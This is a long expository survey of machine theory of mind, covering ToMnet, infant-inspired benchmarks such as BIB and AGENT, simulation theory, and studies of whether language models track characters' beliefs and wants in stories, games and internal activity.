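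In a harder experiment, the agents planned the best route to whichever of four objects they valued most. After seeing one complete journey, ToMnet could predict which object an agent would go for on a new grid. The researchers then heavily penalized movement for a fifth of the agents, so those agents mostly went to the nearest object. If an agent had gone a long way to reach the orange object, ToMnet predicted orange again wherever the agent started. If it had taken the nearest object, ToMnet tended to predict that it would take a nearby one next time. This caution fits the naive utility calculus, in which a short walk is weak evidence of a preference.

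ToMnet also observed three kinds of neural network agents: some that were blind, some that could see the squares around them but had no memory, and some with both sight and memory. ToMnet's summaries separated the three kinds without any labels. They also split the sighted agents without memory into those that explored by keeping to the wall on their left and those that kept to the wall on their right, a difference the researchers had not known about.

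ToMnet needed 32 million training samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, according to a calculation by Jara-Ettinger cited in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023). A baby who learned this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day from birth, or about five every second if she were awake for ten hours a day. So infants either learn far more efficiently or are born with some of the knowledge. Once trained, though, ToMnet needs only a few observations of a new agent to predict its behaviour, and it avoids the slow calculations of inverse planning.

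### ToMnet's false-belief test

Rabinowitz and colleagues made agents visit a star before collecting the object they wanted, to give them a chance to be mistaken. When an agent stepped on the star, there was a one-in-ten chance that the four objects would instantly trade places. The agents in the main test could see two squares in each direction, so they would notice a swap close by. After a swap further away, they would head for where they had last seen their favourite object.

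One experiment adapted the Sally-Anne test by moving an agent past its preferred object, a blue one, to a star at varying distances and then swapping the objects. The agent became much less likely to turn back if it could see the swap, but its next step didn't change if it couldn't. ToMnet predicted both patterns, even though its input showed the whole grid, including every swap. Its predictions were similar even when it was trained only on episodes without swaps.

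Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that an implicit grasp of false belief can arise from observing competent agents who see only part of their world. Their result shows that ToMnet can separate the state of the grid from the agent's response to it, but a more modest explanation would also account for the score. ToMnet could have learned that agents return to where they last passed an object they like, and that changes more than two squares away don't affect their next step. As Andrews argued about Sally, an observer who relies on such regularities need not represent a belief. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need false beliefs with a different origin, such as a misleading sign, but the agents in these experiments held false beliefs only because they missed a swap.

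The separation was also imperfect, and some of the observer's own information affected its predictions about others. In ordinary episodes, ToMnet tended to overestimate the effect of distant swaps on agents that could not have seen them.

The researchers then extended ToMnet to report beliefs explicitly. They made each agent output its best estimate of where each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these estimates from the agent's behaviour alone. It learned, for example, that agents with a narrow field of view are more often wrong. But the training required the agents' own estimates, and people have no such output. Rabinowitz and colleagues admit that the method probably won't scale in this form. They suggest that an observer with some access to its own mental states might learn from those instead.

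### Testing machines like infants

ToMnet's training and test episodes came from the same distribution, so its high scores could partly reflect learned patterns that hold only in that distribution. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* and designed a test to avoid this problem. BIB borrows a method from infant research in which a baby watches several similar events and then sees either an expected or an unexpected outcome. Babies tend to look longer at the unexpected one, so researchers use looking time to measure surprise.

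In BIB, the events are animations of simple shapes on a grid. After eight introductory videos, the program processes two possible endings, one expected and one unexpected. Its surprise at an ending is its largest prediction error at any step. Averaging the error over all the steps gave lower benchmark scores. The program gets the pair right if its surprise is higher for the unexpected ending, so random guessing would score 50%.

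One of BIB's five tasks follows a study that Amanda Woodward published in 1998. An agent repeatedly goes to one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place. Then the objects swap places. Infants expect the agent to go to the same object, even though this means taking a new path. In other tasks, the program must recognise that a new agent may have different preferences, that an agent may choose its less preferred object if a wall surrounds the other, or that an agent fetches a key only when a barrier blocks its way. The last task tests whether the program predicts efficient movement only from agents that have moved efficiently before.

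Gandhi and colleagues supplied 28,000 background episodes that introduce walking, preferences, barriers and changes of agent separately. The test requires new combinations of these elements. The researchers trained three neural networks whose design drew on ToMnet. Two used behaviour cloning and differed in how they summarised the introductory videos. The third predicted the next frame of the video.

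A year later, *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) tried inverse planning on the same tasks. Its model has an added layer that estimates each agent's preferences and reliability, β, over the introductory videos and carries the estimates into the test. An ending counts as surprising if it forces a large change in the estimated goal or reliability, or if none of the model's explanations fits the movements well.

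| Task (percentage of pairs correct) | Cloning, simple network | Cloning, recurrent network | Video prediction | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers an object, not a place | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| Preferences belong to one agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Preferred object out of reach | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| Efficient movement, overall | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 96.0 |
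| Efficient movement, after seeing an inefficient agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 96.6 |
| Use of a key, overall | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 98.5 |
| Use of a key when the barrier blocks the goal | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 99.7 |

The learned models found short paths well, but they tended to predict efficient movement even from agents that had already moved inefficiently. On the preference task, the recurrent and video networks predicted in about 70% of trials that the agent would go to the nearer object. The simple network scored well below chance because it had learned the place instead of the object, although its training episodes contained evidence against this. When a barrier surrounded the goal, the networks often predicted that the agent would go straight to it without the key.

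Inverse planning had large advantages in this comparison. Its designers gave it the objects' positions directly, while the video network worked from images. However, they report similar results for a variant that first extracted the positions from 3D scenes. They also built in how keys and locks work and that agents drop goals they cannot reach, which are among the ideas that BIB tests. So the near-perfect scores are good evidence that a model built on these ideas can make the judgements expected of infants, but they don't show how a machine could acquire them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the engineering gets harder as environments become more realistic and goals more complex.

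### A second benchmark, and real infants

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) compared learning and planning more fairly. Its 3D animations show a cone, cube or sphere jumping walls, climbing ramps and crossing gaps to reach objects. The benchmark tests preferences and efficiency, as BIB does, and adds two kinds of inference from effort. If an agent leaps while a screen hides the middle of its path, there should be an obstacle behind the screen. If it will cross a wider gap for one object than for another, it should choose the first when both are equally easy to reach.

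The learned model was ToMnet-G, an adaptation of ToMnet. The planning model combined inverse planning with a physics engine. In the main results, both models received the true positions of everything in the scene. Each model predicted a path, and its surprise score was the distance between that path and the one in the video.

Shu and colleagues also asked 300 adults to rate how surprising test videos were, from 0 to 100. The surprising video in every pair had the higher average rating, and an individual adult ordered about 91% of pairs correctly.

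| Share of pairs ordered correctly | Kinds of trial seen in training | One type of trial left out of training | One whole scenario left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMnet-G | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Inverse planning with physics | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

On familiar trials, ToMnet-G nearly matched the adults on average, but it had apparently learned that agents avoid hard obstacles and made little use of what the earlier video showed about their preferences. It scored 100% on preference trials where the agent's less preferred object lay behind the harder obstacle, but 57% or 67% where both objects were equally hard to reach. When its training left out trials in which the surprising video showed an agent passing through a solid wall, ToMnet-G ordered only 5% of those pairs correctly.

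Lake, who worked on BIB, and Tenenbaum and Ullman, who worked on AGENT, also co-wrote the 2017 article. The tests therefore reflect principles that these researchers already considered important, though infant studies independently support those principles. The failures show that fairly small networks trained on narrow sets of animations pick up shortcuts, which doesn't mean that learning must fail. Shu and colleagues say that training from scratch on AGENT alone will not work, but that a network might do better after learning from a wider variety of physical scenes.

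Infants first took BIB in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023), which tested 11-month-olds as well as neural networks. The study found that the infants expected agents to direct their actions towards objects. According to a release on the website of the Association of American Universities, the networks showed no comparable understanding of what motivated the actions. The result shows that babies can apply their expectations to unfamiliar shapes after a few videos, whereas the networks had thousands. It does not establish that these expectations are innate, because the infants had almost a year's experience of people.

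In 2022 Hein and Diepold reported in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions* that a video transformer, a network that can relate any part of a video to any other, matched infants' intuitions more closely than the recurrent networks had. But when they analyzed its errors, they found weaknesses that the overall score had hidden.

Some newer tests adapt the same infant experiments for systems that learn from language. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) tests models that process both images and text, partly with cartoons like those in AGENT. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) turns classic developmental experiments into tasks for small language models trained on material such as conversations between children and their carers. These tests don't measure how well a current network would do on BIB or AGENT if it had learned only from watching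 agents move.

### Using oneself as the model

The philosopher Robert Gordon proposed simulation theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became another of its leading defenders. In their view, an observer who is herself an agent can predict a friend's decision by running the friend's beliefs and wishes through her own decision-making. She needs no theory of how people decide, just as an engineer can learn how a wing behaves by testing a model in a wind tunnel, without a theory of airflow.

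Goldman used an example from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Two travellers reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. 96% of people asked said the second man would be more upset. Goldman doubted that they all knew a psychological law that implies this. He thought it more likely that they imagined themselves in each man's position.

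The rival view is that people do have a theory, a body of knowledge about how beliefs, desires and actions are connected. Its defenders pointed to cases where people predict others' behavior wrongly. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported that people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted almost nine dollars to sell it, while people who had been given one wanted about two. People who hear about the experiment seldom expect such a difference. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued that they would expect it if they predicted by using their own decision-making, which should have the same quirk, but would miss it if they relied on a mistaken theory.

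Simulationists replied that people who have not picked a ticket find it hard to imagine having picked one, so they start the simulation from the wrong inputs. This is plausible, but it makes simulation theory harder to test, because its defenders could explain any failed prediction in the same way. Both processes probably play a part. Goldman himself later defended a mixed account in which people rely heavily on simulation and use general knowledge to help set it up.

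### Machines that ask what they would have wanted

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a program along these lines for two-player games. Each player has a goal that the other cannot see, and the players cannot communicate. Each player's neural network receives the game state, the player's own goal and a current guess at the other's goal, and outputs a probability for each action.

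To improve its guess about the other player's goal, the player runs the same network with the other player's position and the guessed goal in place of its own. The network then gives the probability that the player itself would have taken the other's last action in that position with that goal. The player adjusts the guess, usually ten times per turn, to make that action more probable. The method needs no separate model of other players.

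In one game, the two players collect coins of three colours. Each has been assigned a colour, and both receive the same reward at the end:

reward = (coins of A's colour)² + (coins of B's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

The count includes the coins either player has picked up. With three coins in each assigned colour and two in the third, both players get 9 + 9 − 4 = 14. If they had left the two coins of the third colour alone, they would have got 18. So it helps to find out early which colour the other player is after.

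Players who used their own network in this way picked up more coins in their partner's colour than in the useless colour. Raileanu and colleagues compared these players with two programs that learned to predict the partner's next move without representing its goal. The programs predicted about half the moves correctly, but picked up as many useless coins as coins in the partner's colour. In this game, representing the partner's goal helped in a way that predicting its moves did not.

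The method also won 75–80% of contests against the rival programs in a game where two players need the same scarce ingredients. Its advantage was smaller in a game where one player has to hold a door open for the other. Across the three games, it identified the other player's goal correctly and kept to that answer in about 60–80% of episodes. But all these players saw the whole grid, so none could have a false belief about it, and all chose from the same actions and kinds of goals.

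Physical robots can use a related method. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, has built robots that carry a simulator of themselves, their surroundings and other robots nearby. Before moving, a robot tries out possible actions in the simulator and compares the consequences. In an experiment Winfield published with Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu in 2014, a robot used its simulator to predict that another robot, standing in for a person, was heading into danger, and moved to intercept it. When two robots needed help at once, it often wavered between them and saved neither. The simulator mainly predicts where bodies will go, so the robot doesn't need an account of what the others want.

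### Finding the agents

Raileanu's setup identified from the start which shape on the grid was the other player. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) ask how a machine could work out for itself which things are agents. A beetle crossing a path and a leaf blowing across it are both small brown things that move, but only the beetle is trying to get somewhere. They propose that a system should treat something as an agent if the system can predict its movements by adapting its own way of acting.

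An agent was first trained to collect three pieces of food on a 15-by-15 grid. It learned to represent the grid, predict the result of each action and judge how good each result would be. An observing system received copies of these three abilities, then watched an expert play a different game, where the aim was to reach the lower-left edge. The recordings didn't include the expert's actions or rewards, and they contained a decoy that moved at random.

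The observing system predicts what will happen next on the assumption that an agent with its own abilities is at work:

P(next state | an agent is acting) = sum over actions of P(action) × P(next state | current state, action)

The probability the system assigns to an action depends on how good it judges the result to be. The system adjusts all three abilities to bring its predictions closer to what happened. Penalties discourage it from moving far from what it learned in the food game and from spreading probability over many actions. It can then keep much of its knowledge of how actions change the grid, but it has to change its judgement of which states are good, because the expert is seeking an edge instead of food.

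Kuhn and colleagues tested the system by letting it play the edge game. After 35 episodes, its score, averaged over five runs, was far above a random walk's and approaching the expert's. They take this to mean that it had implicitly distinguished the expert from the decoy, since a system that copied the decoy would have wandered.

The evidence is preliminary. The comparison was with a random walk and the expert, not with an otherwise identical system that started from an untrained network, so we can't tell how much the food game contributed. A random decoy is also easy to exclude, because no goal predicts its movements well. A ball rolling steadily downhill would be a better test, because the goal of reaching the bottom would predict its movements. Kuhn and colleagues say they have not yet tried several genuine agents, a partly hidden grid, or an observer whose design differs much from the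 expert's.

### When others are not like oneself

The characteristic error of simulation is projection, which means attributing one's own knowledge or goals to someone who doesn't share them. A three-year-old who says Sally will look where the toy really is may be making this mistake. Goldman regards such errors as evidence for simulation theory, because someone who uses her own mind to model another person has to set aside her own beliefs and sometimes fails.

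Machines can project their own goals onto other agents, as well as their own knowledge. Suppose the observer in the coin game would step towards the red coins with probability 0.6 if its colour were red, and 0.2 if it were blue or green. It watches a player who has no interest in coins and is walking to an exit beyond the red ones. If the observer considers only the three colours and starts by treating them as equally likely, it will think red is 60% probable after one step and 93% probable after three. With each step, it becomes more confident of a goal the player doesn't have, because the player's true goal isn't one the observer could have itself.

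An observer can correct for projecting its own knowledge onto another agent by running the simulation on what that agent has seen. Raileanu and colleagues only needed to swap the players' positions, because both players saw everything. When some things are hidden, the observer has to work out what the other agent could see and what it remembers. This requires either assumptions about how vision and memory work or experience of other agents. ToMnet learned some of this from experience. When Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it on agents with different fields of view, it inferred from past behaviour how far each agent could see, and distinguished more sharply between changes an agent would notice and those it would miss.

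An observer can handle differences in goals and abilities by first assuming that the other agent is like itself, then revising that guess as it watches. Raileanu and colleagues left such differences to future work, but the penalties in *Artificial Empathy* already allow for them. Strong penalties keep the model of the other close to the observer, so the observer will project its own goals and abilities onto the other. With weak penalties it can learn how the other differs, but it needs more observations, as ToMnet did. Kuhn and colleagues chose the penalty strengths by hand and haven't yet tested systematically how much the results depend on them.

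People seem to face a similar trade-off. Nicholas Epley and colleagues reported in 2004 that people judging how others would understand an ambiguous message started from their own understanding and adjusted it, usually too little. They adjusted less when in a hurry and more when paid to be accurate.

A person starts with a good first guess about other people, because they also get hungry, tired and afraid. A program that has learned to collect food on a grid has much less in common with people, and would have to observe people to learn most of the differences.

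## Do language models track what others believe and want?

Unlike ToMnet, which learned about agents by watching them move around a grid, a large language model learns about them mostly from what people have written. Its developers train a neural network to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Much of that text is about people who want things, hide things and misunderstand each other, and keeping track of what each character knows makes it easier to predict how a story continues. So a network might learn some intuitive psychology this way, although Lake and colleagues doubted in 2017 that training on prediction alone would produce it.

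In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, did remarkably well on false-belief tasks. According to *ToMBench* (2024), this suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in such models. Tomer Ullman, who co-wrote the 2017 article, then showed that trivial changes to the stories could make the models fail. In one story, a transparent bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 answered that a character looking at the bag would expect chocolate, even though the popcorn was visible. *FANToM* (2023) notes that a few worked examples, or an instruction to reason step by step, could improve models' scores.

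James Strachan and colleagues gave a wider set of tests to models and people in 2024. GPT-4 did about as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse than people at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 could infer what the speaker didn't know, but often didn't commit to a conclusion.

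These studies mainly measured whether models give the right answer. A model could answer correctly without using that answer when it predicts or chooses an action. It could also answer correctly without having any internal state that corresponds to the character's belief.

### Stating a belief and using it

In a story from the BigToM benchmark, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague then replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. A model succeeds only if it answers correctly for both versions, so it can't succeed by always naming the original milk, and random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) reports that GPT-4 succeeded on 97% of such stories when it had to state the character's belief and 79% when it had to predict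 the character's action. It succeeded on only 40% when it had to infer the belief from the action, which is the problem that inverse planning addresses.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at the drop in accuracy between questions about beliefs and questions about actions. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps. Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. A model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "see" and "believe", so the model has to work out that Mary can't see into a closed can.

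Language models drafted 3,600 of these stories. Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all approved and tested 21 models on them, including some released after the first version of their paper. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
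| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

A score of 15% is far worse than guessing, so GPT-4o must be making a systematic error. It seems to judge Mary as if she had read the first sentence of the story, even though it correctly answers that she doesn't know about the mould. This looks like another case of projection.

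GPT-5 gave the wrong answer about what Mary will do in more than a third of the stories, and differing views of what is reasonable can't explain those errors. They might explain the models' answers to the last question, because some people might call it unreasonable to buy mouldy crisps whatever the buyer knew.

Models did much better when the researchers put their own answers about Mary's knowledge into the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behaviour, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it. GPT-4o improved from 49.5% to 82.8% on predicting behaviour, but only from 15.3% to 42.2% on judging it. So these models can often use a belief once it is stated in the prompt, which is one reason to pair a language model with a separate record of what each person believes.

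A general instruction to think step by step helped less. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned at some length that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control because of the snake. Its reasoning never addressed whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the gap may have narrowed. It hasn't narrowed steadily with each release, though, since o1-preview is almost a year older than GPT-5 and did better on both of the harder questions. The near-perfect scores on the easy question also depend on the stories, which Gu and colleagues designed to be simple. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions another test on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance.

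### Playing with another agent

A model that predicts what Mary will do is still only answering a question. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that tests should also check whether a model adapts its own behaviour to another agent. They call this "functional theory of mind", and call the ability to predict the other agent "literal theory of mind". They measure the functional kind by regret:

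regret = reward from the best possible play against this partner − reward the model actually earned

In the simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, a model that always played paper would have zero regret. A model that chose at random would earn 0 on average, so its regret would average 1 per round.

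| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had countered its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple program that counts past moves | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama-2 predicted its opponent's move correctly in 92% of rounds, yet played little better than at random. The DeepSeek model, trained to reason before answering, played almost perfectly but predicted its opponent's moves poorly. So researchers can't infer how well a model plays from how well it predicts, or the reverse. The DeepSeek model also did badly against an opponent that responded to its moves in a tit-for-tat style, with a regret of 0.91 compared with 0.22 for the counting program.

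Choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability is the equilibrium strategy in game theory, since no opponent can exploit it, and some researchers think AI systems should play that way. Riemer and colleagues reply that this strategy guards against the worst possible opponent but ignores what the player has learned about the actual one. Systems that work with people will mostly meet partners who don't play optimally.

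A more serious problem is that regret depends on how well a model chooses its reply as well as how well it understands its opponent. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B what the opponent's next move would be, its regret was still 0.24 per round, about three times that of the counting program. The model had nothing left to predict, so this regret came from choosing the wrong reply. The researchers suspect that the models have trouble reasoning over a long record of earlier rounds.

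In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a single-round game where the best choice depends on what each player knows. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same list of four words, and must choose the same word without communicating. A player may also be told the other's profession, and both always know who has been told what. Suppose a surgeon and a tailor must choose from "scalpel", "fabric", "needle" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, "needle" is the best choice because it fits both. If only the surgeon knows the other's profession, both should choose "fabric", since the tailor has no reason to think of surgery. If neither knows, both should ignore their own professions and choose "house".

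Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. When neither player knew the other's profession, it did poorly unless the prompt told it to reflect on what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models were small, and they typically reached the expected word in 20–30% of games where one player knew more. Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word about 6% of the time. The better-informed player usually went wrong by choosing its own word or the shared word. For example, a surgeon might choose "scalpel" or "needle" with a tailor who has never heard of the surgeon.

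Gemini's result shows that a model from 2026 can act on information about what another player doesn't know. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios itself, and there were only ten. It also rated the models' written reasoning, although the match rates don't depend on those ratings. Both players were copies of one model, so they may have matched partly because they made the same associations. A model that predicts others from what it would do itself will do best when the other player is a copy. Games between different models, or between a model and a person, would be a harder test.

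### Looking inside the model

Zhu and colleagues looked for beliefs in the internal activity of Mistral-7B, a small model. They gave it versions of Noor's story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They then recorded the activity of its attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another, and trained a probe on each head:

P(Noor believes the statement) = σ(w · x + b)

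Here x is the list of numbers that describes the head's activity, w and b are values the researchers fit to examples, and σ turns the result into a probability. A second probe estimated whether the statement was true. The probes could predict whether the statement was true from the activity of many heads, but for most heads they could not predict what Noor believed. For a group of heads in the middle layers, they predicted Noor's belief with an accuracy above 80%.

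A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers pushed the activity of the most informative heads in the direction that stood for "Noor believes this, but it is false". Correct answers rose from 33% to 66% in stories where Noor missed the swap, and fell from 95% to 85% in stories where she saw it. The share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%. Pushes in random directions changed almost nothing. The activity therefore does influence the answers. Without the push, the model usually answered as if Noor shared its knowledge of the milk, even though some of its heads carried the information that she didn't.

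Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a larger model, Llama-3-70B, answers questions about what characters in a story believe. In a typical story, Bob might fill an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla might fill an opaque cup with coffee, without either seeing what the other does. The model then has to answer what Carla believes the cup contains.

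The model processes the text in 80 successive layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every word. Prakash and colleagues found these steps:

1. In layers 20–34, the model marks the characters and objects by their order of appearance. Bob is character 1 and Carla character 2, the bottle is object 1 and the cup object 2.
2. In layers 33–38, the word for each drink holds the marks of the person and the object that go with it, along with a mark for its own position. The word "coffee" now carries "character 2, object 2, drink 2".
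3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, and copies of their marks reach the last position in the text, where the model produces its answer.
4. Attention compares these copies with the marks stored earlier in the text. They match the marks at "coffee", and the model brings back "drink 2", but not yet the word itself.
5. In layers 52–56, the model uses "drink 2" to find the word "coffee", which becomes its answer.

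Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback because, at a later word, the model retrieves information stored under an address at an earlier word. To test their account, they wrote a second story that introduces Carla first and gives her tea, so the answer is "tea" and its mark is "drink 1". They ran the model on this second story and copied the activity at the last position into the model while it processed the first story.

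The model answered "tea" when they did this after layer 56, and "beer" when they did it between layers 34 and 52. Beer is drink 1 in Carla's first story, so it is what the inserted mark should retrieve, even though it is the wrong answer in that story and doesn't appear in the second. Loose associations between Carla and hot drinks could not explain this result, which held consistently across 80 pairs of stories.

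If the text adds that Carla can observe Bob, the model creates another mark for that sentence. When processing later words, the model uses this mark to retrieve information about Bob, and it can then answer that Carla knows there is beer in the bottle. The evidence about exactly what it retrieves at this step is only preliminary.

The 80 stories were all ones the model answered correctly, so the experiments explain only its successes. The characters are also ignorant rather than mistaken, since nobody refills Carla's cup while she is away. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM stories, where characters do hold false beliefs. But most of the steps above would be just as useful for answering "Who put what into which cup?", which isn't a question about beliefs.

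*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) studied wants as well as beliefs, using conversations in which two people negotiate over food, water and firewood. Li, Shi and Deng describe a model that correctly infers that its partner wants firewood, but then offers water unless the prompt tells it to consider the partner's mental state. To find out where a model holds such information, they took its activity at one layer while it read a conversation, inserted it into a second copy of the model and asked the copy what each person wanted, believed and intended.

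The copy got 33–41% of the wants and 20–28% of the beliefs right with activity from the first few layers of two small models, but at most 13% of the wants and 9% of the beliefs with activity from layer 24. On conversations in which one person tries to persuade another, it got 49–81% of the beliefs right with activity from the first few layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the models encode mental states mainly in their early layers, and report that training those layers improved the models' dialogue.

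This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the other studies, which found beliefs in the middle layers. Activity in the earliest layers stays close to the words themselves, so the second copy could in effect have read the conversation and worked out the answer on its own. High accuracy there doesn't show that the first copy had already inferred what anyone wanted. The experiment is more informative about later layers, where the second copy could no longer recover the answer, though the answer may still have been there in a form it couldn't read.

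### Tracking beliefs without the idea of belief

Llama-3's records of Carla, her cup and her coffee might seem too simple to count as an understanding of belief. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) explain how much an observer can do with such simple records. In their analogy, someone who has never heard of toxins can avoid much poisonous food by rejecting whatever smells foul. She tracks toxicity, within limits, by representing smells. Butterfill and Apperly ask whether an observer could similarly track beliefs by representing something else.

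They build their answer from four principles. An observer first groups movements by the goals they serve. She then assumes that an agent can act on an object only after encountering it, meaning that the object was near enough, in the light and not behind a barrier. Next, she treats the agent as registering the object where it last encountered it, and expects the agent to succeed only if the object is still there. Finally, she expects the agent to act as if the object were where the agent registered it.

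These principles are enough to pass the Sally-Anne task. Sally last encountered the toy in its original place, so she registers it there and will act as if it were there. To predict this, an observer only has to link a person, an object and a place. The observer doesn't need a concept of belief as something that represents the world truly or falsely, rests on reasons and combines with other beliefs.

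Butterfill and Apperly think that infants, chimpanzees and scrub-jays may rely on something like this, and perhaps human adults too when under pressure. Adults are slower to locate a ball when an onlooker has a false belief about where it is, even if the onlooker is irrelevant to the task. This suggests that people track others' beliefs automatically. But adults are also slower to answer an unexpected question about someone's belief than a comparable one about reality, which suggests that full reasoning about beliefs takes effort. If people have both a low-effort system and a more demanding one, that would explain both findings, though Butterfill and Apperly don't claim to have shown that any particular animal or infant uses the low-effort one.

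The shortcut fails when someone is mistaken about identity. Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore but doesn't know that she is also Samantha, so he may keep looking for Samantha elsewhere. An observer who records only a link between Mitch, a woman and a city can't explain why he keeps looking, because a link to Charly is also a link to Samantha.

Like registration, the lookback ties a character to an object and a state. But it does so through words, and "Charly" and "Samantha" are different words. A language model could keep Mitch's two ideas of the woman apart just because it hadn't connected the names. So although the identity test would reveal the limits of an infant watching a puppet, this version may be too easy for a system that reads. A harder version would describe one unnamed person whom Mitch sees from two angles and mistakes for two people.

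The four principles also help locate the failures in *SimpleToM*. Butterfill and Apperly allow registration to cover properties as well as places, so an observer could note that Mary has not encountered the mould. A model that identifies this but still predicts that Mary will report the mould has failed to apply the last principle, which links what an agent registers to what it does. The model can predict her behaviour correctly by using the information it already has, without a richer concept of belief.

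### What can these tests show?

A model may have learned the answer to a false-belief task from its training text, which probably includes many discussions of Sally and Anne. *ToMBench* connects this worry with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people around him. Researchers have responded by writing new stories, and the swapped-activity experiments show that Llama-3 does more than recall a familiar answer. Memorised answers also can't easily explain low scores, since they should raise scores. But models may still benefit from a familiar kind of story. Three models in *SimpleToM* judged behaviour somewhat better when the story involved misleading containers, which psychologists have long used in false-belief tasks.

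Another criticism is that these models reason about text instead of agents. A model that reads "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk" is told what Noor missed, while a real observer would have to notice which way she was facing. Models might also rely on story conventions. If a story's first sentence mentions a hidden snake, readers expect the snake to matter, and a model trained to continue stories might for that reason alone predict that the neighbour discovers it. None of these studies tested that explanation.

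People also learn a good deal about others from text and conversation, and they can understand a character they have only read about. Written cases are a fair test for a system that mostly reads messages, though they don't show that it could interpret a person walking across a room. Riemer and colleagues' games are closer to real interaction because the opponent makes its own moves, but an opponent that always plays rock has no beliefs for the model to track.

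Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft, criticizes researchers more broadly for attributing human-like traits to language models. According to IBM (2026), he reviewed hundreds of papers over two years and found that 57% assumed from the start that the models have such traits. Of the papers that set out to study these traits, 77% concluded that they exist. To mock this habit, he built a neural network from goats in the computer game *Age of Empires II*, where a goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge for 1. He then described the goats in the terms researchers use for AI, which made them seem to cooperate and act as agents.

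People readily see minds behind fluent language, a tendency that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. But the goat example doesn't show that a network cannot track beliefs. A brain also consists of parts that understand nothing, and a large enough herd could in principle run the same calculations as Llama-3. De Wynter's percentages show that many researchers share an assumption, but not how often it led them to a wrong conclusion. And an experiment can be described in psychological terms and still produce results unfavorable to the model, as *SimpleToM* did.

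Riemer and colleagues criticise the more specific assumption that whoever passes a test will reason consistently from one situation to the next. Psychologists expect this of people, so when a four-year-old passes the Sally-Anne task, they assume she can also use what she understands when she hides a toy or plays a game. This lets them treat a short test as evidence of a broad ability. Llama-2 could predict that its opponent would play rock and still fail to play paper, so a language model's pass on the same test supports a much narrower conclusion.

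## What is gained by joining a language model to an explicit model of minds?

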